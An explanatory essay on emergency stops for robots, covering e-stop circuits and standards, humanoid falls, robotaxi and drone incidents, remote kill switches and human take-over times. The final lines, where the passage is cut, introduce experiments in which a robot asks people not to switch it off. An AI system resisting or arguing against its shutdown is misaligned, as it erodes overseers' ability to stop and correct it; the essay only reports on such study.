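Suppose a worker in a car plant sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague and hits the red button. The button contains two pairs of electrical contacts that stay closed and carry a small current while the arm is running. Pressing the button forces them apart through a rigid mechanical link, so they open even if they have started to weld together. The button then latches in the pressed position.

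Because a loss of current stops the arm, a cut cable or a loose plug stops it too. If the button had to send a current to stop the arm, a cut cable would disable the button, and people might not notice until they needed it.

The two pairs of contacts are on separate wires, and a safety controller monitors both. If only one pair opens, the arm still stops, but the controller registers a fault and blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault. Without this check, one wire could fail unnoticed, and the emergency stop would no longer work if the other wire failed later.

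The safety controller is separate from the software that plans the arm's movements. The stop still works if that software crashes or keeps issuing commands because a camera fault hides the colleague, because the safety controller acts on the power that the motors need to carry out the commands. The international standard on emergency stops, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), requires the stop to override all other functions in every operating mode. Software that has learned to control the arm cannot cancel the stop, provided it has no access to the safety controller.

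*E-Stop*, a page by the safety-sensor maker Leuze, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends dangerous movement, from emergency switching-off, which shuts down the energy supply. There may still be voltage at the motor drives after an emergency stop, even when it removes drive power, so an electrician cannot rely on the red button to make the wiring safe to touch.

Without brakes, a robot arm that lost power would coast if it was moving and sink if it was raised. Most industrial arms therefore have spring-loaded brakes in their joints. Electromagnets hold the brakes open while the robot is running, and the springs close them when the power goes off. Electric robots, by far the most common kind, stop faster and more safely than hydraulic or pneumatic ones, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

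To reset the stop, somebody has to release the button deliberately, usually by twisting or pulling it. Under ISO 13850, the reset must not itself start the machine, so somebody has to give a separate start command, preferably after checking that everyone is out of the way.

The button also has to be easy to hit. Some designers put a collar around it to prevent accidental presses, but guidance from the European Commission rejects full collars in principle because they can obstruct access.

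ISO also requires designers to make the stop safe enough that people can press it without considering the consequences. Engineers therefore have to work out in advance whether a sudden halt could drop a load or create another hazard, because the worker has no time to do so.

### Three stop categories

The international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop:

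- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once. It suits a slow, wheeled floor cleaner, which rolls only a few centimetres without power.
- A category 1 stop slows the machine under control and cuts the power once it is at rest. It suits a large arm swinging a car door, because braking abruptly could throw the door or damage the gears.
- A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest under control and keeps the power on. It suits an arm that holds a heavy part while a worker screws it in, pausing when she leans close and continuing when she moves away.

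An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, since a fault could set the motors moving again if they still had power. A protective stop can be category 2 as long as the safety controller monitors the arm and cuts the power if the arm moves.

A dynamically stable humanoid needs power to stand, so both kinds of emergency stop make it fall unless it can sit or kneel before losing power.

### How reliable does the stop have to be?

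The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety circuits by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The level depends on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that would keep the circuit from doing its job, such as stopping the robot. Engineers calculate this probability from how long the components last, how many channels the circuit has and how many faults the monitoring detects. In a two-channel circuit, they also have to guard against a single cause, such as overheating, disabling both channels.

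ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, sets a default level for each safety function. The 2025 edition requires more than 20 of these functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The table shows four of the functions, with default levels from IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The last column gives the failure rate that ISO 13849-1 allows at each level.

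| Safety function | What it does | Default level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous machine functions | c | Fewer than 3 |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that the protective devices control | d | Fewer than 1 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when a worker does not hold a switch correctly | d | Fewer than 1 |
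| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second | d | Fewer than 1 |

The emergency stop button has the lowest requirement. The previous edition generally required level d for safety-related control functions. The button's requirement is probably lower because people use it rarely and as a backup, whereas a protective stop may have to work every time somebody walks up to the robot.

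At the limit for level c, a robot running day and night would have about one dangerous failure every 38 years. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working eight hours a day, would have about 88 a year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a failed stop matters only if somebody needs it before the monitoring or a routine test reveals the fault.

Designers can depart from the default levels if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. The 2025 edition also adds a separate class for very weak robots, which usually need only level b, and a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions says the normal stop should reduce misuse of the emergency stop, which some workers treat as an ordinary off-switch.

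### Teaching pendants and wireless stops

Workers who program a robot may have to stand within its reach, holding a portable control called a teaching pendant. OSHA warns that in a large, complex system they can activate the wrong function by mistake. The pendant therefore has a three-position enabling switch as well as a red button. The robot can move only while the worker holds the switch in its middle position, and it stops if she lets go or squeezes hard.

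The switch has a third position because a frightened person may either let go or clench. With a two-position switch that stopped the robot only on release, a worker who clenched her hand in panic would keep the robot moving. With a three-position switch, clenching stops the robot. When she relaxes her grip, the switch passes through the middle position again, but the robot must stay stopped until she has released the switch completely.

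The speed limit gives her extra time. At 250 millimetres per second, the robot travels about 33 centimetres if she takes 1 second to react and it takes 0.3 seconds to stop.

A portable emergency stop can also give workers false confidence, because pressing the red button on an unplugged pendant may not stop the robot. An earlier edition of the emergency-stop standard (ISO, 1996) advised designers to avoid confusion between active and inactive controls.

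Mobile robots can't trail a cable, so some operators carry a wireless stop. The transmitter sends a coded message many times a second to show that the link is working and nobody has pressed the button. If the robot receives no valid message within a set time, such as half a second, it stops. It therefore also stops if the transmitter's battery runs out, radio interference blocks the signal or the operator walks out of range. A phone app that only sends a "stop" command lacks this protection. If the wireless connection drops, the command never arrives and the robot carries on.

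A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels another half a metre before a half-second time limit expires. A shorter limit reduces this distance, but brief interference will stop the robot more often, and staff who are tired of false stops may look for a way to disable the system.

### Why the button is only a backup

ISO calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers from using it in place of safeguards such as fences and sensors.

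Suppose an arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second. A colleague takes 1 second to notice and press the button, and the machine takes 0.3 seconds to stop. If the arm kept its full speed until the end, it would travel

1 × (1 + 0.3) = 1.3 metres

The true distance is slightly shorter because the arm slows down while braking. With a sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds in place of the colleague, the arm travels only

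1 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4 metres

Better brakes would not help the colleague much, because the arm travels a metre before they engage. The one-second estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that her hand is close to the button. If she first has to walk 3 metres, the arm travels more than 3 metres. The sensor's response time is realistic, since according to Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, pressure-sensitive safety mats should respond in less than a tenth of a second.

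Engineers use similar reasoning to decide how far from a hazard a sensor has to detect people. The traditional formula, from the standard ISO 13855, is

S = K·T + C

*S* is the minimum distance between the hazard and the point of detection. *K* is a person's approach speed, *T* is the total time the sensor takes to respond and the machine takes to stop, and *C* allows for how far someone can reach past the point of detection before the sensor responds.

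Suppose a laser scanner at ankle height monitors the floor around an arm. The standard value of *K* for a walking person is 1.6 metres per second. If *T* is 0.4 seconds and *C* is 1.1 metres, because a worker's outstretched hand can be well ahead of her ankles, then

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.1 = 1.74 metres

The formula applies to a worker who keeps walking, so it does not include her reaction. If a colleague with a button replaced the scanner, *T* would rise to 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 3.2 metres. The colleague would also have to watch that boundary all day without a lapse in attention.

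A mobile robot needs more room because it also moves towards the person. If the care-home humanoid walks at 1 metre per second and stops in the same 0.4 seconds, it needs up to 0.4 metres more, or about 2.1 metres in total. Many corridors are narrower than that, so the humanoid would stop for every resident it met in them.

Engineers can instead let a robot touch people but limit its force and make it stop on contact. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes limits on force and pressure and distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which the German Aerospace Center drove a robot holding sharp tools, such as a screwdriver or a knife, into soft tissue. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. A robot that is harmless with an empty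 gripper may therefore be dangerous when holding a knife.

### How industrial robots injure people

Korean accident records suggest that an emergency stop button could not have helped many victims. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured their operators. In 191 of them, or 52 per cent, the robot caught or crushed part of the operator's body. Another 134, or 36 per cent, were collisions.

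A worker whose hand is trapped under a gripper may be unable to reach the emergency stop button. Even if a colleague presses it, the brakes may hold the gripper in place. ISO 13850 therefore requires that an emergency stop not impair functions that release trapped people, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, has a section on moving a robot without drive power.

About 46 per cent of the accidents happened while the robot was in operation, typically during abnormal tasks such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly, or inspecting products. Another 43 per cent happened during maintenance, and the rest during installation or preparation. People doing this work are often within the robot's reach, where a fence no longer protects them. A robot that is standing still may only be paused between steps, and OSHA notes that complex programs can include movements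 so infrequent that workers do not expect them.

An emergency stop alone does not make a robot safe to maintain. ISO does not count it as protection against an unexpected start, and a colleague who does not know that someone is inside the fence could reset the button and restart the robot. The maintenance worker should disconnect the energy supply, padlock the switch and keep the key. Even then, springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders can still hold dangerous energy.

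Experience does not remove the danger. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* recounts the 1984 death of a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience, who was trapped between the back of a robot and a steel safety bar. In another case, from an OSHA presentation, a robot completing an automatic cycle pinned an employee against a guardrail. In both cases, the robot crushed the person against equipment meant to keep people away from it.

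Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering dangerous areas. This may put too much blame on the victims, since workers are more likely to reach into a running machine if stopping it properly means a long restart and a missed production target. The figures also don't measure how often emergency stops succeed, because they leave out workers who escaped injury when somebody pressed the button in time.

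### Humanoids that staff could not quickly stop

Most of these rules were written for factories. The first part of ISO 10218, whose European edition is CEN's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can access, so it covers neither the care-home humanoid nor a household robot such as NEO. Prather and Keller add in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active balancing. The average humanoid in their survey weighs 66 kilograms and could trap a toddler or an elderly person if it fell.

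Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, said at a trade show in May 2025 that humanoids lacked even "that easy big red button", according to Tech Briefs (2025). Some humanoids have a button that cuts the power, so she probably meant one that brings the robot safely to rest. A standard for robots that balance actively, ISO 25785-1, was in development at the time.

Wise also mentioned a recent video of a humanoid having a "meltdown". It probably showed a Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid, hanging from a stand in a workshop. The robot suddenly thrashed its arms and legs and dragged the stand along while people nearby backed away. To press a button on the robot's body, they would have had to reach past its arms. A wireless stop would have let them halt it from a distance.

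In March 2026, a video from a Haidilao hotpot restaurant in Cupertino, California, showed employees struggling to restrain a dancing humanoid robot as it scattered tableware. One of them appeared to be looking for the controls on a phone, and the video doesn't show what other controls the staff had. The company denied that the robot had malfunctioned and said it had been too close to a table. But staff also need a quick way to stop a robot that is working correctly if it is in the wrong place.

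The most detailed allegations about a humanoid's emergency stop are in a lawsuit against Figure, the company that tested its robots at BMW. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025. He alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

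According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel alleges in his complaint that he pressed Figure for an emergency stop to protect employees near the robots, and that the company cooperated at first but then largely abandoned the effort. The law firm DDG reports that he recommended maintaining a certified emergency-stop system, and that Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, citing a "change in direction". Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are false.

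If the robot did punch the refrigerator, an emergency stop would probably not have prevented the first blow. A fist moving at 5 metres per second covers half a metre in a tenth of a second, before anyone could press a button. The button might have prevented a second punch, but protecting the employee from the first would have required keeping them out of reach or limiting the robot's speed and force.

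## When does stopping a robot cause harm?

Some robots can do harm by stopping. Without power, a walking humanoid falls over and a drone drops out of the sky. A driverless car may stop in front of a fire engine. An emergency stop is safe for a factory arm bolted to the floor, which is harmless once it stands still.

### Falling humanoids

Suppose a humanoid weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor. The energy it releases in a fall is its mass times gravity times that height:

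70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

A robot that falls when it is stopped can release slightly less energy than a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 6.3 metres, because its centre of mass comes to rest a little above the floor. If the robot is 1.8 metres tall and topples without bending, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. If its knees give way, it lands closer to its feet, where it may hit anyone it was helping out of bed.

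Brakes can hold up a factory arm, but they don't solve this problem for a humanoid. In a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid with every joint braked and unpowered is not necessarily safe. If its joints lock in mid-stride, it may topple.

Engineers at Siemens built a test cell to find out how this affects the safety standards. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. A Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, moves one-inch cubes between two workstations behind a light curtain. Everything up to the stop command uses conventional safety components. An ordinary Siemens emergency stop ends with a pair of contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power. The humanoid cell has no contactors and instead sends the robot a wireless command to stand still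 and keep its balance. The robot also stands still if the connection drops.

The last step of the stop therefore depends on the robot's balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. Nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously, so the engineers cannot assign a performance level to the stop as a whole, however reliable the other parts are. They tentatively compare it to a category 1 stop, but if the power stays on, it is closer to category 2, which the standard does not allow for emergency stops.

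### Kneeling, freezing and falling well

As an example for future standards, Prather and Keller's report outlines a scale of responses to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column of the table adds the main danger that remains with each response.

| Level | What the robot does | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts all power immediately | It falls whichever way it was leaning |
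| 1 | Brakes its joints | It may topple in a locked pose |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever its surroundings | It may curl up on top of somebody |
| 3 | Looks around, then plans and carries out a move to a safe state | Its sensors or software may be what failed |
| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a power failure would not endanger anyone nearby | It cannot do some useful tasks |

At level 4, the robot would keep a pose from which it could only fall away from people. A care-home robot could not do this while lifting a resident, because it has to lean towards her, and a fall would be worst during that task.

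A humanoid could also kneel before its power goes off. If kneeling halves the height of its centre of mass, a fall releases about 310 joules instead of 620. But kneeling takes time and requires working legs and level ground.

Another option is to freeze the arms while the legs keep balancing. This would suit a robot that is hitting something, but humanoids also use their arms to balance, so freezing the arms mid-step could cause a fall. Most safety standards forbid a stop from creating new hazards. As Prather and Keller note, a humanoid may have to recoil or shift its weight to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone.

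The simplest precaution is distance. Prather and Keller give the example of a clear zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction the robot is moving. When somebody enters the zone, the robot stops walking and stands with both feet on the ground. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, the zone covers about 9 square metres, which is most of a small bedroom.

#### Deciding whether to stay upright

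Whether a humanoid can stop upright depends on what it is doing when somebody presses the stop button. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained software to assess this for the G1. In simulation, they issued stop commands at random moments while the robot walked and ran, and trained a controller to bring it to a standstill. They also trained one estimator to predict the chance that the controller will succeed and another to score the danger from the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stay upright only if both estimators have given favourable readings over a short period. Otherwise, its joints resist movement as it goes down to soften the fall.

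The controller succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated stops, which started from recorded human movements not used in its training. It could recover at speeds up to about 2 to 3 metres per second. A care-home robot would rarely move that fast, but a 3.6 per cent failure rate still means a fall in one of every 28 stops.

When the robot was bound to fall, the estimators wrongly approved an upright stop in 3.89 per cent of cases, and 99.78 per cent of the stops they approved succeeded. If these figures describe the same 179,650 stops, they imply that the robot would also make a controlled collapse in about a third of the cases in which it could have stayed standing. That trade-off is reasonable in an empty warehouse, where a collapse mostly risks damaging the robot, but not beside a bed, where the robot could fall on someone.

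Success rates like these are hard to fit into existing standards, which grade a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour. Prather and Keller argue that balance depends on the task and the surroundings, and that a robot can fall even if none of its parts has failed. They want tests of how often a robot stays balanced in particular situations, such as carrying a load or recovering from a push.

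*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a monitor that runs during ordinary work, so that the robot can react before it reaches a position from which it cannot stop safely. Ding and colleagues object that such a monitor provides a probability, not a guarantee that an inspector could certify. A cruder method, capping the robot's speed well below the highest speed from which it can recover, slows the robot but is much easier to check.

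Nathan Bivans, the chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a humanoid should first slow down, change its route or pause, so that it needs fewer emergency stops. This is sensible when the robot has noticed the hazard, but it doesn't help a person who presses the stop button because the robot hasn't noticed the hazard.

#### ISO 25785-1

ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for robots that balance actively, was still a committee draft in June 2026, according to ISO, and national experts were starting to comment on it. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and hope to publish it around May 2028.

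Even then, it will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover robots for homes or medical use, so it will not settle how the care-home humanoid should stop. ISO refers makers of those robots to other standards, including ISO 13482 on personal care robots. Under that standard, they should minimise instability, but Prather and Keller note that its stability tests are borrowed from wheelchairs, which do not walk.

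### The Cruise accident of October 2023

A self-driving car can cause harm by pulling over when it should stay where it is. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the software then misclassified the accident as a side-on collision, and the car began to pull over with the woman still underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, reaching about 7 miles per hour according to the California DMV. She survived with severe injuries.

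Pulling over is often the right response to a collision, since a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. But this car had a person underneath it, so the only safe action was to stay where it was.

Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found three errors. The software failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. The last error probably mattered because a car already beside the kerb would have little need to pull over.

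In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision. The company estimated in its recall notice that the old software could have caused a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such crashes would be far too rare for California's test stages to reveal the fault.

Quinn Emanuel also examined the dispute over what Cruise had told officials about the dragging. Cruise's summary of the report says the firm interviewed 88 people and did not establish that staff had meant to mislead anyone. Staff played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but did not point it out. In 2024 NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its accident reports.

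### Cars that stopped in a power cut

Stopped Waymo cars blocked traffic during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Videos showed several in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Most of the cars' decisions went well, and Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day. The delays came from cars that asked a remote worker for confirmation.

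A small shortage of remote workers can stop a large part of a fleet. Suppose 300 cars each reach a dead traffic light every ten minutes and request help at one light in five. Together they send 6 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 4. The queue grows until about 100 cars are waiting, each for about 25 minutes. It stops growing at that point because waiting cars send no new requests.

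A hundred cars waiting at junctions can close a district, though a single one is only a nuisance. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that at least one city official said Waymo's cars had impeded emergency vehicles. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately.

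Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It is now giving the cars more information about power cuts so they can cross junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a check that Waymo introduced out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

### Aircraft

An aircraft cannot stop in the air and switch off. If a pilot cuts the motors of a 2-kilogram drone at 60 metres, the fall releases nearly 1,200 joules of energy, almost twice as much as the humanoid's fall, although air resistance absorbs some of it.

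Drones need a plan for when they lose their radio link. A typical small drone hovers briefly in case the link returns, then climbs to a preset height and flies back to its take-off point. If the battery is too low for that, the drone lands where it is. EU rules for several classes of drone require a reliable way to regain the link or to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to people on the ground and in the air.

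Any response a drone is programmed to make when it loses its control link can go wrong. Landing immediately is dangerous over a motorway, and returning requires working navigation. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault stopped it from turning back as programmed. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

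The last resort is flight termination, in which the pilot or an automatic system brings the aircraft down, usually by cutting the motors and sometimes by opening a parachute. This may destroy the aircraft, but it is better than letting it fly on towards a town.

A kill switch has to work when other controls have failed. In July 2019 a 95-kilogram drone went out of control during a demonstration at Goodwood, in southern England. According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the operator used the kill switch, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace used by airliners, until its battery ran out and it fell in a field about 40 metres from occupied houses. Giving the switch its own radio link and power supply makes such a failure less likely, but the added parts could malfunction and bring down a drone that is working properly.

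### Devices in and on the body

The European Parliament's warning about switching off devices in the body applies most clearly to pacemakers, because some patients would faint within seconds if theirs stopped. If a pacemaker misreads the heart's signals, a doctor can usually hold a magnet over the patient's chest to make the device pace at a fixed rate regardless of those signals. On an implanted defibrillator, a magnet usually suspends the shocks but leaves the pacing on. In both cases, the doctor disables one function without stopping the pacing that may be keeping the patient alive.

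Automated insulin pumps use a similar compromise. They adjust the dose based on readings from a glucose sensor. A wrong reading could cause a fatal overdose, but if the pump stops completely, someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours. Many systems therefore continue at a preset rate when the readings stop.

Robots that support or operate on people can also injure them by switching off. An exoskeleton that holds up a paralysed person would drop its wearer if its knees went slack, so when it stops it has to lock its knees or lower the wearer into a chair. A surgical robot that stops should hold its instruments still, and staff need a way to open by hand the jaws of any instrument that is gripping tissue.

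### Who holds the remote off-switch?

A remote off-switch lets one person stop thousands of robots, which is useful if they all have the same dangerous fault. It can also stop thieves from using what they steal. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and the machines were useless when they reached Chechnya because the dealer had locked them remotely.

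A remote stop command also works for anyone who steals the password. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars or set off their horns. The dealership had fitted the remote switches to use on customers who missed payments. Most of the cars were probably parked, but someone who gained access to a command that cuts power to a fleet of humanoid robots could make them all fall at once.

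The weakness may also be in the robot. In September 2025 security researchers published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 that Siemens tested. An attacker within range could take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. Robotics researchers have given such problems less attention than collisions and falls. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety.

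Designers can make a stop command much harder to misuse. The robot can check a digital signature that proves who sent the command, and a serial number that lets it reject an old command that an attacker has recorded and sent again. The company can let each employee stop only a few robots, and require two people to approve a stop for the whole fleet. However, the second approval takes time, which matters if a faulty update is making every robot dangerous.

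None of this protects against jamming. If a robot stops when it loses its radio link, anybody with a jammer can stop it without a password. If designers let the robot carry on without the link, jamming can prevent the operator from stopping it.

The best protection is to make the stop as harmless as possible, by having the remote command send the robot to a safe state instead of cutting its power. A thief could then make a thousand humanoids stand still, which would be expensive and annoying, but no 70-kilogram robot would fall on anyone.

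### Choosing a safe state

Designers usually have to prepare several safe states, because the right one depends on what the robot is doing and what has gone wrong.

| Situation | Probable safe state | What the machine has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid is standing beside a bed | Keep standing, with both feet down | Whether it is balanced and whether someone is leaning on it |
| A humanoid is already falling | Go down slowly, away from people | Where the people are |
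| A car has hit something | Stay still unless nobody could be underneath | What it hit and where that person or object is now |
| A car's sensor fails on a motorway | Drive to the hard shoulder | Where the shoulder and the other cars are |
| A drone has lost its link | Return, or land in a clear area | Its position, its battery level and what is below it |
| An insulin pump has lost its sensor readings | Continue at a preset rate | That the readings have stopped |

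A robot that chooses between safe states has to be very sure of what it perceives. Suppose that a car that stays in its lane after a collision has a 1 per cent chance of a second serious crash, while pulling over is certain to cause equally serious harm if somebody is underneath it and is otherwise harmless. The car should then pull over only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 per cent. Software that has just detected a pedestrian in front of the car and then lost track of her cannot be more than 99 per cent sure that nobody is underneath.

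A robot's perception is also likely to be at its worst when it needs a safe state, since a failed camera or a collision may be the reason for stopping. Designers can make the fallback less dependent on the main sensors by giving it separate ones, such as a pressure sensor under a car that detects a trapped person even if the cameras have lost her. They also need a default for when the robot cannot tell which situation it is in. The default is usually for a car in a city to stay still and for a slow humanoid to keep standing. A fixed-wing drone has no equivalent, because it has to keep flying or come down.

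## Can a person step in soon enough, and will they?

When a robot cannot detect a problem, designers often rely on a person to step in. Suppose a night nurse sees the care-home humanoid walking towards a resident asleep in a chair. She has to notice that it is not slowing down, understand that it has failed to detect the resident, decide to stop it, and press the button. If she succeeds at each step nine times out of ten, she completes all four only about two times in three.

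### Watching a machine that usually works

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people to monitor machines, a task they do badly. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and an operator watched for faults. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A classic remedy for inattention was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

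A person becomes less likely to step in soon enough as the robot improves. A nurse who has to correct a humanoid robot five times a night will watch it, but after six months without an incident she will probably get on with her other work.

### The Uber crash of March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

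| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification and expects no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second | Still looking down |
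| 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software classified the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road.

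Uber programmed the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake violently for false alarms. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Even after the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not if it would just reduce the speed of the impact.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors, but the NTSB also cites a British test in which the same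 car model avoided a crash dummy or slowed down significantly.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Uber banned phones and had a camera pointing at the operator, but it rarely checked the recordings. Through the checks it did make, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule in the 11 months to February 2018. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash.

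The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and an operator who first saw the woman then would have had only 1.9 seconds to start braking as hard as possible.

### How long people take to take over

Drivers who take over from automation usually need longer than that. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The time from an alert or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button averaged 2.72 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 38 metres in that time, before it starts to slow down. In urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds, so a typical driver who first saw the woman in Tempe after the bend might still have hit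 her, though at a lower speed.

Take-over times vary widely between situations. The table shows how some conditions change them, with the corresponding distance at 50 kilometres per hour.

| Condition | Change in take-over time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds | +18 metres |
| Having had one's eyes closed* | +1.19 seconds | +17 metres |
| Driving in traffic instead of on an empty road* | +0.49 seconds | +7 metres |
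| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 seconds | +4 metres |
| Getting an alert instead of none | −0.58 seconds | −8 metres |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second | −14 metres |
| Getting an audible alert instead of a purely visual one* | −1.41 seconds | −20 metres |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Almost all of these experiments took place in simulators, and only five studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator know they are being tested, so they may be more alert than a driver on a routine commute. *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a later presentation by Martens and Zhang (2020), pointed out two more limits. Some drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and the unusually slow drivers are the ones who crash. The analysis also measured how quickly people took over, not how well, and a driver can grab the wheel quickly but steer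 into the next lane.

People also need time to understand what is happening. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency hasn't had that time. Skills also deteriorate without practice, so even an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring the process may be out of practice when a fault requires unusual skill.

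A person who is looking at a hazard may still not step in soon enough. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle, apparently because they had come to expect the car to avoid it.

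Bainbridge concluded that when a fault develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A humanoid robot falls in about a second, so even an attentive person cannot be expected to prevent the fall by pressing a button.

### Switching off a robot that objects

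A person who notices the problem with plenty of time to act may still not want to stop the robot. Two laboratory experiments tested whether people would switch off a robot that asked them not to.

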